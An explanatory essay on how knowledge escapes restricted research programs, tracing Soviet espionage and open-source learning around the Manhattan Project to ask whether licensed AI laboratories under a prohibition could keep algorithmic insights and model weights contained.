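# How knowledge escapes restricted research programs, and whether licensed AI laboratories could contain theirs

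## What is a restricted research program, and how does its knowledge get out?

A restricted research program is one that law, license or secrecy confines to authorized people and places. The best-known case is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Governments have also restricted work on codes and ciphers, uranium enrichment and the smallpox virus. Knowledge has left all of these programs, in different amounts and by different paths. Diffusion is the general name for the spread of knowledge or artifacts from their developers to others, by any route.

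The same problem now arises in plans for artificial intelligence. Some authors propose a general prohibition, which would forbid developing general autonomous AI (systems that can pursue goals across many fields with little human direction) except in licensed laboratories. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes the purest version, in which one international facility develops advanced AI and a global moratorium stops everyone else. The facility would work out how to build such systems safely, but exempting it makes sense only if its findings do not let others build what the rule forbids.

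Hausenloy and colleagues notice this difficulty in their own plan. Today's AI models are "black boxes", meaning that nobody can follow the internal computations that produce their answers. One way to make them safer would be to get the same ability out of a smaller black box. But anyone who learned that method could apply it to the largest existing models and make them much more capable, so the safety result would also show how to build what the plan forbids. They propose vetting research before the facility shares it, even with researchers from member countries. That seems right, but vetting covers only the results that the facility decides to release.

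### What an AI laboratory holds

A modern AI model's behavior comes from an automated training process, not from code that developers write line by line. The process adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the count at hundreds of billions to trillions. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without knowing how it was made.

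Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to produce the weights. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Calculation on that scale needs thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and hard to hide, so most plans for a prohibition start from a limit on compute. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for instance, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

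An algorithmic insight is a technique or design know-how that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to build. As insights accumulate, they produce algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that AI would keep improving even under a compute limit lower than the amounts now in common use, because developers would keep finding better algorithms and data. To counter this, Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time, and Scher and colleagues would restrict some of the research itself.

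The licensed laboratories would exist mainly to do alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. But alignment research overlaps with other AI research. For example, the method with the smaller black box is both a safety result and an algorithmic insight.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

A laboratory's knowledge is partly explicit and partly tacit. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, takes her definitions of these terms from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store, copy and send it without meeting. Tacit knowledge has not been put into that form, and perhaps cannot be. People acquire it by practice or from someone who already has it.

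The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell," and gave the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist may not know how he keeps his balance, or may be quite wrong about it, and still ride perfectly well. A study of his movements could identify some of the separate muscular acts, but a learner who practiced each one would still have to discover the knack of combining them.

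Polanyi argued that even when one person teaches another to ride a bicycle, the instructions leave a gap that the pupil closes by his own effort. In doing so, the pupil learns something the teacher could not tell him. Polanyi thought the same of professional skill. A medical student can read a list of a disease's symptoms in a textbook, but the list is useless to him until he has learned to apply it at the bedside.

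He did not think the boundary was fixed. People can turn part of a skill into explicit knowledge by attending to its details. A thief who copies every document still lacks the staff's tacit knowledge, which gives a restricted program some protection that nobody had to design. That protection shrinks as the staff write more down.

### Six routes out

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of posts by the researcher Ben Cottier, lists open publication, replication, theft and leaks among the ways AI developers' work spreads. The ways can be grouped into six routes according to the controls that can act on them: espionage, authorized publication, people who change employer, inference from a visible product, theft of the artifact itself, and independent rediscovery.

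In espionage, someone with access secretly passes information to an outside party, as Soviet spies did with blueprints from the Manhattan Project. Background checks and staff monitoring can catch some spies. Compartmentalization, which means giving workers only the information their task requires, limits what each can take. Hausenloy and colleagues want all of these measures for their facility. None of the measures stops a trusted employee from passing on the information the job does require, and the few people who direct the work need to see most of it. Classification, a government's legal marking of information as secret, adds the threat of prison, which may deter a spy but cannot undo a leak.

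Some knowledge gets out through authorized publication, when the program or its government deliberately releases a result. Carrigan gives the example of a 1960 report by Gernot Zippe on the centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium. The specifications in the report later helped Iraqi scientists with their own centrifuges. Publication control applies here, meaning any rule or agreement that delays, edits or prevents the publication of research. It works only if the reviewer can foresee what a stranger might do with the result, and it comes too late for anything already in print.

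People who change employers take their tacit knowledge with them, along with whatever they remember of the documents. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that staff sign non-disclosure agreements, which forbid them to reveal secrets, and non-compete clauses, which forbid them to work on similar projects after they leave. Former employees still keep their skills, and both measures depend on a court being able to enforce them against the person who left.

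The nuclear record also suggests that foreign trainees who return home may spread more knowledge than scientists who are recruited abroad. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid Russian weapons scientists to keep working at home so that they would not sell their expertise abroad. But Carrigan finds that states with successful nuclear programs almost never recruited foreigners for significant work, and instead sent their own scientists abroad to train and then brought them back. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites by 2003. An international AI facility would have this problem by design, because its staff would come from many member states and presumably go home. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that broad membership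 trades off against security, and suggest admitting only a narrow group to the most advanced research.

Outsiders can also learn from a visible product, such as a device on sale, a service they can query or a test they can detect from a distance. When they see that it works, they know the goal is reachable. With AI they can also use distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The laboratory can restrict who uses the product and how much of its output they see. Vetting staff and guarding documents doesn't help, because outsiders don't need access to the laboratory. Releasing nothing would prevent most of this learning, but it would also remove the benefits that are supposed to persuade countries to join.

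Theft of the artifact itself differs from espionage because the thief does not need to understand it. Anyone who copies a model's weights has a working model. The relevant controls are physical guards, encrypted hardware and an air gap, which means keeping a computer off every outside network. Publication control does not help, and compartmentalization helps only if it keeps people away from the file, since dividing up the knowledge of how to train a model does not protect the trained model. Copying a file can also be harder to notice than the theft of a machine because the owner still has the original. After the theft, the main remaining control is on the chips the thief needs to run the model.

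Independent rediscovery happens when outsiders find a withheld result through their own research. A licensed laboratory cannot prevent this by controlling its own staff, documents or computers. Only controls on the outsiders can, such as limits on their chips or on what they may study. Even if nobody leaks a secret, it is worth keeping only until someone else works it out.

### Measuring containment by time saved

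The seriousness of a leak therefore depends on how much sooner it lets the recipient reach a goal, not just on whether the secret "got out." Even a leak of every page hardly matters if it saves a rival only three weeks, but one that saves ten years of work is a disaster for containment.

Suppose outsiders' own progress halves the computation they need every *h* years, and a leaked algorithmic insight immediately cuts it by a factor of *g*. If their own progress continues at the same pace, the leak saves them *h* × log₂ *g* years. As an invented example, suppose a forbidden system needs 100 times more computation than outsiders have, and *h* is one year. They would close the gap in about 6.6 years on their own, or about 3.3 years with a leaked insight worth a factor of ten. The saving could be close to nothing if they were about to find the same insight themselves.

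The time saved also depends on what else the recipient lacks. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one calls for twelve months. If a country needs a year to build its data center and would have found the missing technique within eight months anyway, stealing the technique saves it no time.

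Even a temporary delay can be valuable. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy analyst Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when society can strengthen its defenses. According to an article in Lawfare, restricting access to a new model gives computer security defenders time to repair software before attackers have the same tool, but it also holds back the model's benefits. Toner does not think such a buffer can last indefinitely, because the cost of reproducing any fixed capability falls quickly once someone has reached it.

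Her argument concerns criminals and terrorists, however, and she says she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, the danger a general prohibition mostly aims to prevent. Delay is still useful against that danger because it gives researchers time to solve alignment. Finke observes that most proposals to limit AI expect the limits to end eventually. How long the secrets must be kept then depends on how long alignment research takes, and Scher and colleagues think it could take decades.

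Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that the core techniques of AI are already well known, that rival states can match the best systems within months, and that restricting access gains a few months at most. That estimate comes from a market in which some companies sell access to their best models and others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A general prohibition would close those channels for new systems of the forbidden kind, so the estimate probably would not hold under one. Their point about known techniques would still hold, because no license can withdraw what researchers everywhere have already read, and outsiders would start from there. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that serious enforcement would lead governments to control what researchers may publish,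 and perhaps where they may travel.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Much of the evidence comes from nuclear weapons, and scholars disagree about how well it transfers to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. Secrecy is one of the more comparable parts, since both fields have spies, trusted insiders and rivals close behind, but the works disagree on the lesson. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying that key ideas would leak even from an AI project as secure as Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, and that rivals would stay close behind. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as proof that secrets can be kept, since it employed 130,000 people at its peak and its nature stayed hidden. The project hid its purpose from the public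 but lost its designs to a determined state, so both readings fit the facts. A general prohibition would have to keep knowledge from both the public and determined states.

The comparison is weaker on materials. A state that knows exactly how to build a bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and difficult to make. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that AI has no such physical bottleneck. Others in Hatz's review answer that advanced chips can partly serve as one, because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Advocates of chip controls admit that chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect than uranium. They also admit that the release of trained weights, which has no direct nuclear parallel, could undermine controls on hardware.

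Another difference, more important for licensed laboratories, is that in AI a leaked algorithmic insight itself reduces the number of chips an outsider needs. Toner asks readers to imagine a nuclear parallel, in which the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking until the traces in a large plot of soil were enough. Nuclear technology has not developed that way, and the material for a bomb remained hard to obtain after many of the secrets had leaked. Containment is therefore probably harder for AI than the nuclear record suggests.

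## What did spies take from the Manhattan Project, and how much time did it save?

General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, and his security officers had to hide it from Germany, Japan, and the Soviet Union, which was then an ally. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Energy Department history, no German or Japanese spy got inside, and German physicists learned little beyond rumors of an Allied bomb. Soviet intelligence did much better. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) cites a Soviet estimate that Soviet spies delivered 10,000 typewritten pages.

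### Groves's security system

Groves relied above all on compartmentalization, but at Los Alamos it applied strictly only to nonscientific employees. Carr (2020) explains in *Oscar Seborer* that scientists had broader access and could attend technical meetings across several divisions. This exception mattered a great deal because the most damaging spy was a scientist.

The project also vetted its staff and used undercover agents to assess suspects. One agent worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years, and others posed as electricians, exterminators or gamblers. Wartime censors largely kept the subject out of the press, but a Cleveland newspaper printed the name and location of Los Alamos, mentioned the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its director, and hinted that people there were making explosives, as the Atomic Heritage Foundation recounts. The director of the Office of Censorship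 still called the bomb the "best-kept single secret of the war," according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*.

The project's official historians counted more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, along with about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage. These figures became public only in 2014, when the Energy Department released the volume on security, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943, for instance, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Employees who broke the rules usually got a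 reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act.

Officials thought this effort had worked. In a passage of the official history written in 1944, they acknowledged that spies had tried, but believed that quick action had stopped "any substantial amount of Project information" from getting out. The Federation of American Scientists' *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* relates that this page stayed secret until 2014, when the Energy Department released it after outsiders noticed it was missing. By 1944 Klaus Fuchs had been giving atomic secrets to the Soviet Union for more than two years. The officials based their confidence on the cases they had detected. Most of their investigations followed up loose talk, which a spy who quietly hands papers to a courier doesn't produce.

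### The spies and what they had access to

The first secrets came from Britain, before the Manhattan Project existed. In July 1941 the MAUD committee, a group of physicists advising the British government, reported that a bomb was feasible. Moscow had a summary within about three months. Historians usually name John Cairncross as the source, though he later denied it. He was private secretary to a minister who saw secret papers, and one of five well-known Soviet agents recruited at Cambridge. Ord notes that the Soviets got the summary at about the same time as American scientists, perhaps slightly earlier.

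Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had taken refuge in Britain from the Nazis. He joined British atomic research in 1941 and offered his services to Soviet intelligence later that year. He worked on the theory of the uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, then joined the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos in August 1944. He was one of the few people who knew both how to produce the bomb material and how to design the weapon. Fuchs gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, before the Americans had tested it, and kept passing information after he returned to Britain in 1946. American codebreakers exposed him through Venona, the program that deciphered wartime Soviet cables. He confessed in January 1950, about eight years after he began spying.

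Theodore Hall, a junior physicist at Los Alamos, volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union in late 1944, when he was 19. He was a communist, and he said he feared that other powers could blackmail the Soviet Union if it didn't have the bomb. His account of the design was less detailed than Fuchs's, but it gave Moscow a second source to compare with his. The FBI learned of Hall in the early 1950s, again from Venona. He admitted nothing under questioning, and the government dropped the case because it would not reveal the codebreaking in court. The public learned of his spying in 1995.

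David Greenglass was an Army machinist who worked on the explosive parts of the plutonium bomb. He passed what he knew through his wife to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who ran a network of industrial spies. "I was young, stupid, and immature, but I was a good Communist," he said later. Fuchs's confession led the FBI to his courier, then to Greenglass and finally to the Rosenbergs, whom the government executed in 1953.

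Two other sources escaped public notice for more than half a century. Soviet intelligence recruited George Koval, an American citizen, while he was living in the Soviet Union. He became a radiation officer at Oak Ridge in 1944 and, according to Ord, passed details of one bomb component, probably in 1945. He became publicly known in 2007, when Russia honored him posthumously. Oscar Seborer, an Army technician with some training in electrical engineering, worked at Oak Ridge and then Los Alamos. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, identified him from FBI files. In 1955 a communist lawyer who had been Seborer's contact wrote in a note to a trusted comrade that Seborer "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb." The lawyer burned the note, but the comrade was an FBI informant. Seborer had left the country four years earlier, and he died in Moscow in 2015.

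Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, rejects a 2020 newspaper report's suggestion that Seborer probably knew more than the other spies there. He found no evidence of exactly what Seborer took, but he used the work of Seborer's groups to reconstruct what he could have seen: the circuit that fired the detonators, some measuring techniques, and perhaps how crews assembled the weapon. Seborer would have known nothing about producing plutonium and little about the physics of the explosion. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) gives the same assessment. The laboratory is judging its own security, but the argument rests on job records and explains why a man so close to the weapon could give away only a small part of it.

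Four spies at one laboratory provide a rough test of compartmentalization. It seems to have limited what Greenglass and Seborer could take, but it did much less to limit Fuchs, who was supposed to understand how the parts fitted together. Even the limits on technicians had gaps. The laboratory's head of security confirmed in 1956 that wartime staff could leave safes open while an authorized person was watching, and that someone with a little nuclear physics could have worked out the general principle of the bomb from information in Seborer's last division.

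The list of spies is probably incomplete. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the Canadian part of the project, passed on what he knew and small samples of uranium in 1945. The authorities uncovered him in 1946 after a Soviet code clerk defected. Bruno Pontecorvo, his Italian colleague, fled to the Soviet Union in 1950 and always denied having spied. Ord also lists a physicist called "Perseus," who supposedly delivered 237 summaries of secret research papers in 1943. But Klehr and Haynes conclude that Soviet intelligence invented Perseus to protect Hall, so the source of those summaries is uncertain.

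### Why vetting failed

Most of these people spied out of conviction. The Communist Party had thousands of American members, many of them highly educated, and many physicists had belonged to it before the war, but only some were willing to pass secrets. Screening for communist ties would therefore have turned up far more loyal scientists than spies, and excluding them all would have deprived the project of people it badly needed. Groves also had to accept the members of the British mission, including Fuchs, largely on Britain's word.

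Counterintelligence officers had some success against Soviet recruiting. In 1943 they discovered approaches to physicists at the University of California, Berkeley, put the physicists under surveillance, and had some of them drafted into the Army and assigned to other work. The following year they dismissed several employees suspected of passing secrets at the project's laboratory in Chicago. But the spies who did the most harm had usually volunteered, so there was no recruiting to detect. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were all at Los Alamos at the same time, but none knew that the other two were spying, so catching one during the war would not necessarily have exposed the rest.

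After the war, Groves told Congress that his system had aimed mainly at leaks and indiscretions, and less at disloyalty. Screening more closely for disloyalty might have helped, but Seborer's later career suggests that it would have been difficult. In August 1949 his commanding officer at a Navy laboratory recommended removing him as a security risk because of his communist associations. A review board overturned the decision three weeks later, and in 1950 the laboratory concluded that it could keep him. The reviewers were right about his politics but had no sign that he had ever spied. OSTI concludes that, given the size of the Soviet network and the number of sympathizers, it is highly unlikely that anyone could have kept spies out of the project altogether.

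### From the spies to the Soviet bomb

For about a year the Soviet government did almost nothing with the British report. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and a weapon that might take three years to build could not stop it. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and its foreign spies, also suspected a trap because the material from the Cambridge agents looked too good, according to the historian David Holloway (*David Holloway's Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). Stalin approved a research project only in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work and a warning from a Soviet physicist who had noticed that American journals were no longer publishing research on nuclear fission.

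The physicist Igor Kurchatov became scientific director of the Soviet bomb program. When he first saw the British report in late 1942, he judged that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had thought. The next major gain was learning, by March 1943, that a reactor running on ordinary uranium could make plutonium, which could replace the enriched uranium that was so hard to produce. *Stalin & the Bomb* (Carnegie Quarterly, 1995) quotes Kurchatov as writing that the intelligence let his team "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem." Later reports contained measurements that Soviet physicists could not yet have made. One described a property of plutonium that affected the whole design of the bomb, before they had any plutonium to measure.

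Kurchatov could share very little of this intelligence. He showed some of it to Yulii Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, and passed the rest to other scientists as suggestions in meetings and seminars. They credited him with remarkable intuition, or assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem. Many learned of the espionage only around the time the Soviet Union collapsed. The secrecy protected the spies, but it also forced most of the staff to work through results that their director already had on paper.

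Beria trusted neither his spies nor his scientists, and he used each to check the other. According to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, Khariton's team had to verify everything in Fuchs's description because nobody could be sure it was reliable. Beria also sent a physicist who had watched an American nuclear test in 1946 to observe the first Soviet test from a few kilometers away. Shortly after the explosion, Beria drove up to ask him whether it looked like the American one.

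After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's top priority. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov decided to copy the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly and already had information about the design. Their copy was probably not exact, since reproducing every part would have cost more than adapting the design. The Soviet Union tested the bomb on August 29, 1949, and the explosion was about as large as those at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

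The hydrogen bomb shows what Soviet scientists could do without a reliable stolen design. In 1948 Fuchs passed on the American ideas of two years earlier. The Soviet leadership set up two groups and gave his material to only one. The American ideas were misleading, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who was in the other group, proposed the concept that the Soviets tested in 1953. They tested their first bomb using the more powerful two-stage principle in November 1955, three years after the Americans. That month the project's leaders wrote to Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, that they did not know whether the Americans had found the same principle but thought they probably had. Holloway takes this as good evidence that the Soviets had not stolen it. This three-year gap was shorter than the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic bombs, although by the 1950s the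 Soviets had a nuclear industry and an experienced staff.

### How much time did the spies save?

The best-known estimate, from Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, is that spying saved the Soviet Union roughly two to three years. Holloway thinks it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. Soviet physicists had made substantial progress on their own before the German invasion stopped them in June 1941. Khariton and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich had calculated roughly how much material a bomb would need, but the war kept them from publishing the paper. Holloway also points to Soviet physicists' independent work on the hydrogen bomb. This evidence supports his view that they could have built the atomic bomb without spies, but it doesn't determine a date, so his estimate is an informed judgment.

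Other estimates are somewhat lower. OSTI says espionage probably saved at least 12 to 18 months, and Ord gives the usual range as one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Ord cites, bases his estimate of two years mainly on the plutonium route. The Soviets learned of it in March 1943. Without espionage, they might have had to wait until August 1945, after the Americans had used a plutonium bomb and published an official account of the project. But this 29-month head start saved less than 29 months of work, and a larger project could have done much more with it. In 1943 the Soviet project had about 20 scientists, and in May 1945 its leaders were still asking for only 400 more people at its main laboratory.

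The historian Michael Gordin argues in *Red Cloud at Dawn* that the Soviets spent so much effort checking the stolen data that it is an open question whether they finished sooner, although the data certainly spared them much uncertainty. His argument is a useful warning against counting every stolen page as work avoided. But checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, and Kurchatov also learned from the reports which routes were worth pursuing, so the espionage seems to have saved some time.

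A better case for a low figure rests on the time the Soviets needed to obtain uranium and build the facilities to turn it into plutonium. They could not test a bomb until they had both a working design and enough plutonium, so the later of the two set the date. Suppose, as an invented example, that the plutonium would have been ready in 1949 with or without the stolen design. That design saved a year if Soviet physicists would otherwise have finished their own in 1950, but it saved nothing if they would have finished in 1948.

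Plutonium was slow to arrive, and in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough uranium to make it. Groves was trying to control the world's uranium supply, and claimed that year that the United States had about 90 percent of it. Soviet teams searching defeated Germany found roughly 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov said saved a year on the first experimental reactor. The lowest of the usual estimates of the time saved by all the spying is also about a year, though a year saved on one reactor need not mean a year saved on the bomb. The large deposits that supplied most of the early project's uranium turned up in 1946 in the Soviet zone of Germany.

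The reactor that was to produce the plutonium started in June 1948 and then had serious problems. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that they could not meet that date. Even with the American design, the Soviets finished about two years behind their own schedule. According to Soviet figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the project in 1951, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it. The total was more than four times the Manhattan Project's peak workforce, but the Americans had a ready supply of ore from the Belgian Congo.

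The effects of industry and espionage are hard to separate, however, because the spies also reported on reactors and enrichment, and without those reports the plutonium might have come later. An estimate of one to three years saved therefore seems reasonable for espionage as a whole, but not for the stolen bomb design alone.

American forecasts make the spies look more important than this. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013), a dissertation on US atomic intelligence, reports a consensus among American officials and scientists that the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb was 1953. The test came almost four years earlier, but Fuchs and the other spies don't explain the whole gap, because the forecast was poor for other reasons. After the war the government had dismantled much of the organization that correctly judged the German bomb project, and analysts largely guessed at Soviet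 progress from the American and German experience. If Holloway is right that the Soviets would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without spying, the forecast would still have been one or two years too late.

Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the British and American programs roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. The British report fits the short end of that range, but it also shows how long a leaked idea can go unused. Britain shared the report with the American government in 1941, but Lyman Briggs, who headed the US program at the time, filed it away without showing it to his scientists, until a physicist from the British program flew over to ask why nobody had responded. Stalin's government had the report almost as early but committed only a small research project to it. He ordered the full effort on August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and later told Kurchatov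 to spare no expense. By then Kurchatov had physicists who could check what Fuchs had sent, and the state could supply the mines, factories and prison labor to build a bomb. A country without those physicists and resources could have received the same 10,000 pages and still had no bomb in 1949.

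## What can outsiders learn without a spy?

Soviet physicists were thinking about a bomb before any spy reported to them, and they relied heavily on foreign journals. Khariton and Zeldovich used an open paper by Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Birmingham, to calculate how much uranium a bomb would need. Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the same paper was the basis for the secret memorandum that led the British government to set up the MAUD committee. In February 1941 Maslov, a physicist in Kharkiv, urged the Soviet defense commissar to start military work on uranium. He based his case, in *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy* (Maslov, 1941), on "numerous recent research papers (most of them published abroad)."

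Rivals sometimes missed useful research that had been openly published. In 1940 an American group published its discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and other physicists protested that this helped Germany. Ord finds that the countries with the most to gain from the paper seem to have missed it. Soviet scientists noticed it three years later, after their spies had told them about plutonium.

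### What silence gave away

By 1942 American physicists had largely stopped publishing on fission. Georgy Flerov, who had helped discover a natural form of fission in 1940, was then training as an engineer for the Soviet air force. He noticed the gap in American journals and concluded, correctly, that the United States had a secret project. He wrote to Kurchatov, with pages of calculations, and got no answer. In April he wrote to Stalin that if the West built a bomb first there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

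Nobody knows whether Stalin saw the letter. Flerov also wrote to Sergei Kaftanov, the government's science official, who did receive his letter and helped propose a uranium program that September. But by then Moscow had the British report and news of German work, and The New York Review of Books doubts that Flerov's letter would have been enough by itself. Ord puts the first Soviet suspicions earlier, in 1940, when the names of prominent physicists and chemists began to disappear from the journals.

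Flerov learned that a project existed but nothing about how it worked. Ord is unsure whether the United States could realistically have avoided revealing that much. The project could have kept publishing harmless papers under the same names, but this would have taken up the time of the people it most needed. A licensed laboratory would have the same problem if it published freely and then stopped publishing on one subject. It could avoid this by publishing nothing from the start, but outsiders could not then check its safety claims.

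### Proof that a bomb was possible

Groves told Congress in 1945 that "the big secret" was "that the thing went off," and that the world's physicists learned more from this than they could have from anything else. The testimony appears in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003). Ord similarly calls feasibility a single bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Before August 1945, a government could not tell whether a bomb would take years or decades or how much it would cost, and it might spend a fortune and get nothing.

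Learning the single bit that a bomb can work may be enough to change a government's decision to build one. Suppose a bomb project costs 10 units and a working bomb is worth 30 to the government. If officials give the project a one in five chance of success, they expect a return of 6 and turn it down. After they see someone else's bomb explode, they expect a return close to 30 and go ahead, even though they know no more than before about how to build one.

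Stalin's decisions roughly fit this picture, since he had Fuchs's description of the bomb but ordered the full effort only after Hiroshima. But the bombing also showed him what the weapon did to a city, and Holloway believes he feared the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement. It is hard to say how much of the Soviet effort came from the proof of feasibility and how much from that fear.

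The German physicists are a clearer case because they had no stolen papers and their government had already fallen. In August 1945 the British were holding ten of them in a country house fitted with hidden microphones. When the BBC announced the bomb, Werner Heisenberg, the best-known of the ten, thought that some dilettante had fooled the Americans. Within three hours the group had accepted the report and begun to discuss how much material such a bomb would need. Heisenberg was confused about this at first, but about a week later he gave the others a lecture that got the main physics roughly right. He had already worked on fission for years, however, and historians still disagree about whether he had been unable to solve the problem during the war or had never tried very hard.

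### The Smyth Report

Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a book about how it had made the bomb. Groves had commissioned it from the physicist Henry Smyth. The book described the methods for enriching uranium, the reactors, and the production of plutonium, but left out the design of the plutonium bomb and some other technical matters.

Groves expected the project's scientists to scatter after the war and talk. An official account would set a clear limit on what they could say, so that the government could prosecute anyone who went beyond it. The scientists wanted an account that gave citizens the facts they needed to debate atomic policy. Groves thought that the broad outline, including which production methods had worked, would come out in the newspapers anyway, and that the details needed protection. Critics at the time thought it was more important to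 protect the outline. They reasoned that a country that knew which methods worked would work out the details along the way, but without the outline it might spend years on a method that failed.

The Soviet Union quickly translated the report and sold it widely. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn recalls in *The Gulag Archipelago* that he had a copy for two nights in a labor camp and later lectured on it to fellow prisoners in a Moscow cell. One of them, a famous biologist who had heard nothing about the bomb, filled in parts that Solzhenitsyn had forgotten or not understood.

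The bomb project itself got less from the book, since its leaders already knew much of the content. Ord thinks the book mainly confirmed spy reports that the leaders did not fully trust. That helped a program that checked everything, but the book would have helped a country with no spies far more.

The Army's first edition of the Smyth Report, of about 1,000 copies, included a sentence about an unforeseen effect that had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors from running. Groves had considered this a borderline secret, and someone removed the sentence before Princeton University Press published its edition in September 1945. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, yet their version contains the missing sentence word for word. The American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed this in 1948 and concluded that a Soviet expert had read the report very closely.

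Ord also writes that the discrepancy alerted the Soviets to the problem's importance. This may be true, but the translation shows only that someone had the sentence and thought it worth including. The 1945 British edition reportedly kept it too, so a translator could have found it there without knowing that anyone had tried to hide it. Either way, the deletion failed because the first edition was already circulating.

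### What a test reveals from a distance

A nuclear test also scatters debris that the wind carries across borders. The Soviet government said nothing about its first test in August 1949, but the US Naval Research Laboratory helped detect it, and President Truman announced it three weeks later. The Americans had set up their detection system just in time, and Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, thinks the test might otherwise have stayed secret.

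It is much harder to tell whether debris can also show a rival how a bomb works, and the hydrogen bomb is the disputed case. The argument began over how much Fuchs had helped the Soviets. In May 1952 the physicist Hans Bethe wrote to the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission that it could not have been much, because every important point of the early American program had turned out to be wrong. Edward Teller, the bomb's leading advocate, replied that Soviet scientists might have corrected the errors and be well ahead. Six months later the United States tested the principle that did work, in an explosion called Mike.

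If Fuchs did not give the Soviets a working principle, they must have got it some other way. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1990, Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued that the United States gave it away by testing Mike. They said the fallout held clues to the conditions inside the bomb, and that good radiochemists could have worked back from these to the principle.

Khariton and another Soviet veteran denied this in the same magazine in 1993, writing that Soviet radiochemistry was not good enough at the time to learn anything useful from Mike. Soviet scientists had tried, however. Sakharov recalls in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected boxes of fresh snow after the test, hoping to find fallout in it, but a chemist poured the concentrated sample down the drain by mistake.

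The timing of the Soviet work is better evidence than the denials. German Goncharov, a Russian weapons scientist, used closed presidential archives to show that Soviet designers pursued an unworkable approach until early 1954, more than a year after the Mike test. They would hardly have done so if the fallout had shown them the right one. Goncharov also found that Fuchs had passed on an idea that later became central to the American design, but Soviet scientists did not see its use, and neither did the Americans until 1951.

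Some caution is still warranted because Russian scientists were then quarreling bitterly with intelligence officers over credit for the Soviet bombs, which gave the scientists a reason to play down outside help. Foreign scholars also cannot use the archive that Goncharov cites. Even so, the evidence suggests that Hirsch and Mathews were wrong about what happened, though they may have been right that a better laboratory could have done it. The American tests did make the Soviet effort more urgent, but that effect did not depend on chemical analysis.

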